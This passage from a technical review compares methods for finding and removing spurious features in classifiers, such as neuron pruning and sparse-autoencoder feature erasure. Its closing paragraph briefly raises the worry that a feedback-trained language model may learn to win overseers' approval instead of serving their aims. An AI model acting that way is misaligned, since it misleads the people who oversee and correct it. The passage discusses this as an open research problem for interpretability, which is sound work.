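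CRAYON, the method described in the training section that guides attention with yes-or-no answers, also has a version that removes neurons. Lee and colleagues showed workers up to three image patches for each of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before the output. For the bird task, workers judged whether the highlighted patch was on the bird's body. One worker judged each patch, and a neuron counted as irrelevant if the majority of its patches did. The software then removed the irrelevant neurons and retrained only the final layer. The table gives percentage accuracy for the worst group on the first two tasks and for images with shuffled backgrounds on the third.

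| Task | Neurons removed | Original | After removal | Attention guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,034 | 28.4 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 76.0 |
| Smiles in portraits | 1,871 | 32.6 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Nine kinds of object | 407 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 80.9 | 81.7 |

Removing neurons produced large gains on both two-class tasks, though attention guidance did better on all three tasks. Extra training without guidance didn't help much on any of them, so the gains don't come from longer training. Nobody tested removing the same number of neurons at random. That control would have been useful, particularly for the portraits, where the classifier lost 91% of its neurons.

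Removing neurons barely helped when there were nine classes. Lee and colleagues explain that a concept irrelevant to one class may be relevant to another. For example, a neuron for wheels is useless for recognising a dog, but deleting it also affects the vehicle class, where it is needed. Removing only the neuron's connection to "dog" would avoid this, but workers would then have to judge each neuron separately for every class.

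Like an outline, the bird question also fails to rule out misleading cues on the bird itself, so a neuron that responds to misleading plumage would pass. Looking inside a model solves that problem only if the reviewer judges what a feature represents as well as where it is active.

### Labels and language models as judges

Much of the later work on autoencoders uses SHIFT to test the autoencoder, without a human judge. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. For each feature, they gave it five texts and five words the feature promotes, and it scored the feature's relation to gender and to profession from 0 to 4.

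The team labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the judge's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), then reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This is moderate at best and may be lower on features not used to adjust the instructions. The judge tended to miss real connections. Under SHIFT's rule, missing a connection with nursing would mean deleting a useful feature, so the team kept every feature that scored at least 1.

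Karvonen and colleagues also tried using labels for the proxy to choose features, and *SAEBench* (2025) adopted this approach to avoid the cost and possible bias of a language-model judge. It reports that the chosen features match the intended concepts, according to both people and a language model. *Aligned Training* (2026) used the benchmark to show that, on Pythia-160M, its autoencoder training method separates the proxy from the task better than standard training at every sparsity level tested.

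*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar method on an image model. It splits the training images by whether they contain the proxy, then removes every feature whose average activation is higher by at least a set margin in the images with the proxy. Using labels to pick features is reasonable for comparing autoencoders, but these tests can't show whether a reviewer without labels would pick the right ones.

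The most striking gain from a new kind of autoencoder has this problem. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes autoencoders specialised to find concepts that are rare in general text. Starting from five biographies, the researchers retrieved 8 million tokens of related text and continued training ordinary autoencoders on it. They report that this raised worst-group accuracy in the biography test from 76.0% to 88.5%.

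But the 76.0% and the row's other two figures are identical to those that Marks and colleagues got from human judgement. Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels to choose which features of the specialised autoencoder to remove, and tried removing between 1 and 200 of them to find the number that gave the best profession accuracy on held-out data. The gain therefore combines the effects of a better autoencoder and a better-informed choice of features. After retraining, the difference was half a percentage point.

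The table separates the studies by who chose the features and what the chooser had to know beforehand.

| Study | Who chose | What they had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | The researchers | The task |
| Singla and Feizi | Five workers per neuron and class | The object |
| Lee and colleagues | One worker per image patch | The task |
| Yin and colleagues | The researchers | The proxy |
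| Karvonen and colleagues, first version | A language model | The task |
| Karvonen and colleagues, second version | Labels | The proxy |
| *SAEBench* and *Aligned Training* | Labels | The proxy |
| *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* | Labels | The proxy |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Labels | The proxy |

### Features that the autoencoder misses

A reviewer can judge only the features on the list. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used, the unexplained part ε accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. If a proxy is in that part, the reviewer has no description to judge and no feature to switch off. The threshold also excludes features that each have a small effect on the classifier, though many of them together could matter.

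Muhamed and colleagues showed how much missing features can weaken the removal of a proxy. They cut each ordinary autoencoder from 32,768 features to the first 4,096 and repeated the removal, using labels to choose the features. Profession accuracy was only 80.5%, and the answers still matched gender 68.2% of the time. Retraining the classifier didn't help, with accuracy at 80.0% and the gender figure at 68.8%. A classifier retrained on one-sided data keeps using the proxy if it is still readable. Specialised training of the same small autoencoders raised accuracy to 89.6% and reduced the gender figure to 52.2%. This comparison is much fairer than the headline one because both sides used labels to choose the features.

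An autoencoder is most likely to lack features for rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which a large autoencoder had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as street intersections. Gender appears in nearly every biography, so it is about the easiest proxy for an autoencoder to learn. A hospital's tag that appears on a few hundred films might never get its own feature.

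Even common concepts can be missing by chance. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same activations learn partly different features when only their random starting values differ. They combine several autoencoders, either by training them separately and averaging their reconstructions or by training each new one on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. Both methods amount to joining the lists of features. The combined autoencoders can remove a proxy better than a single one can, but again the test uses labels to choose the features. With five autoencoders, a human reviewer could have up to five times as many features to choose from, including many near-duplicates if the autoencoders were trained separately.

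### Features that mix the proxy with the task

Removal also assumes that each feature belongs to either the proxy or the task. Suppose one feature responds to the word "nurse" only in women's biographies, so it provides real evidence about profession, but only for women. Keeping it leaves male nurses at a disadvantage, while removing it loses information the classifier needs about female nurses. The only remedies are a finer autoencoder or retraining with other features to make up for the loss.

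The reviewer may not notice the mixture, because the display shows only the strongest examples. Marks and colleagues found that annotators often described features by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as a preference for plural nouns. In one example from Singla and Feizi, a heat map covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and only the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. They also found that in 95% of cases, a description based on five images held for the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most. This supports the descriptions for the strongest 5% of images but provides little evidence about weaker activations.

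Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss proxies that have no specific location in an image, such as gender or race, because neither heat maps nor altered images show them well. The portraits described earlier had the same problem, but in text, words like "she" and "husband" make gender obvious.

### From two professions to a deployed model

The number of features a reviewer must judge depends on how well software can narrow the list. In the biography test, that number grew slowly with model size. Yin and colleagues report that SHIFT selected 49 features on Pythia-70M and 71 on Gemma-2-9B, a model more than a hundred times larger. At a minute each, judging 71 features would take just over an hour, far less work than outlining thousands of images.

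Other tasks need many more judgements. Singla and Feizi's study required 5,800 for less than a quarter of ImageNet's classes, and CRAYON's removal of neurons reached its full effect only when workers had judged nearly all of them. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) looks for background cues in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. There are 4,096 internal directions to check, and the paper describes inspecting them all by hand as intractable. Its method uses GPT-5-mini to score how strongly each direction relates to "background" or "location" and switches off those that score 3 or more out of 5. This makes the workload manageable, but somebody must first suspect that the model relies on the background.

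A deployed model also usually has more than one use. All the biography tests leave the language model's parameters fixed and correct a linear classifier that chooses between two professions. Gender is irrelevant to that choice, so removing it does no harm. But a general-purpose assistant needs gender to choose the right pronouns, and permanently deleting the gender features would damage that ability. The failure of neuron removal with nine classes suggests that this conflict also arises in models with far fewer uses than an assistant.

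Marks and colleagues hope their approach will eventually help with a harder case. A language model trained on human feedback may learn to win its overseers' approval instead of doing what they want, and the training data may contain no examples where the two differ. The biographies had the same kind of gap, since no female professor appeared in training. A reviewer can easily see that "husband" is irrelevant to nursing, but a feature for seeking approval might activate on the same polite, helpful text as a feature for being helpful. None of these studies tests whether people could tell the two features apart.
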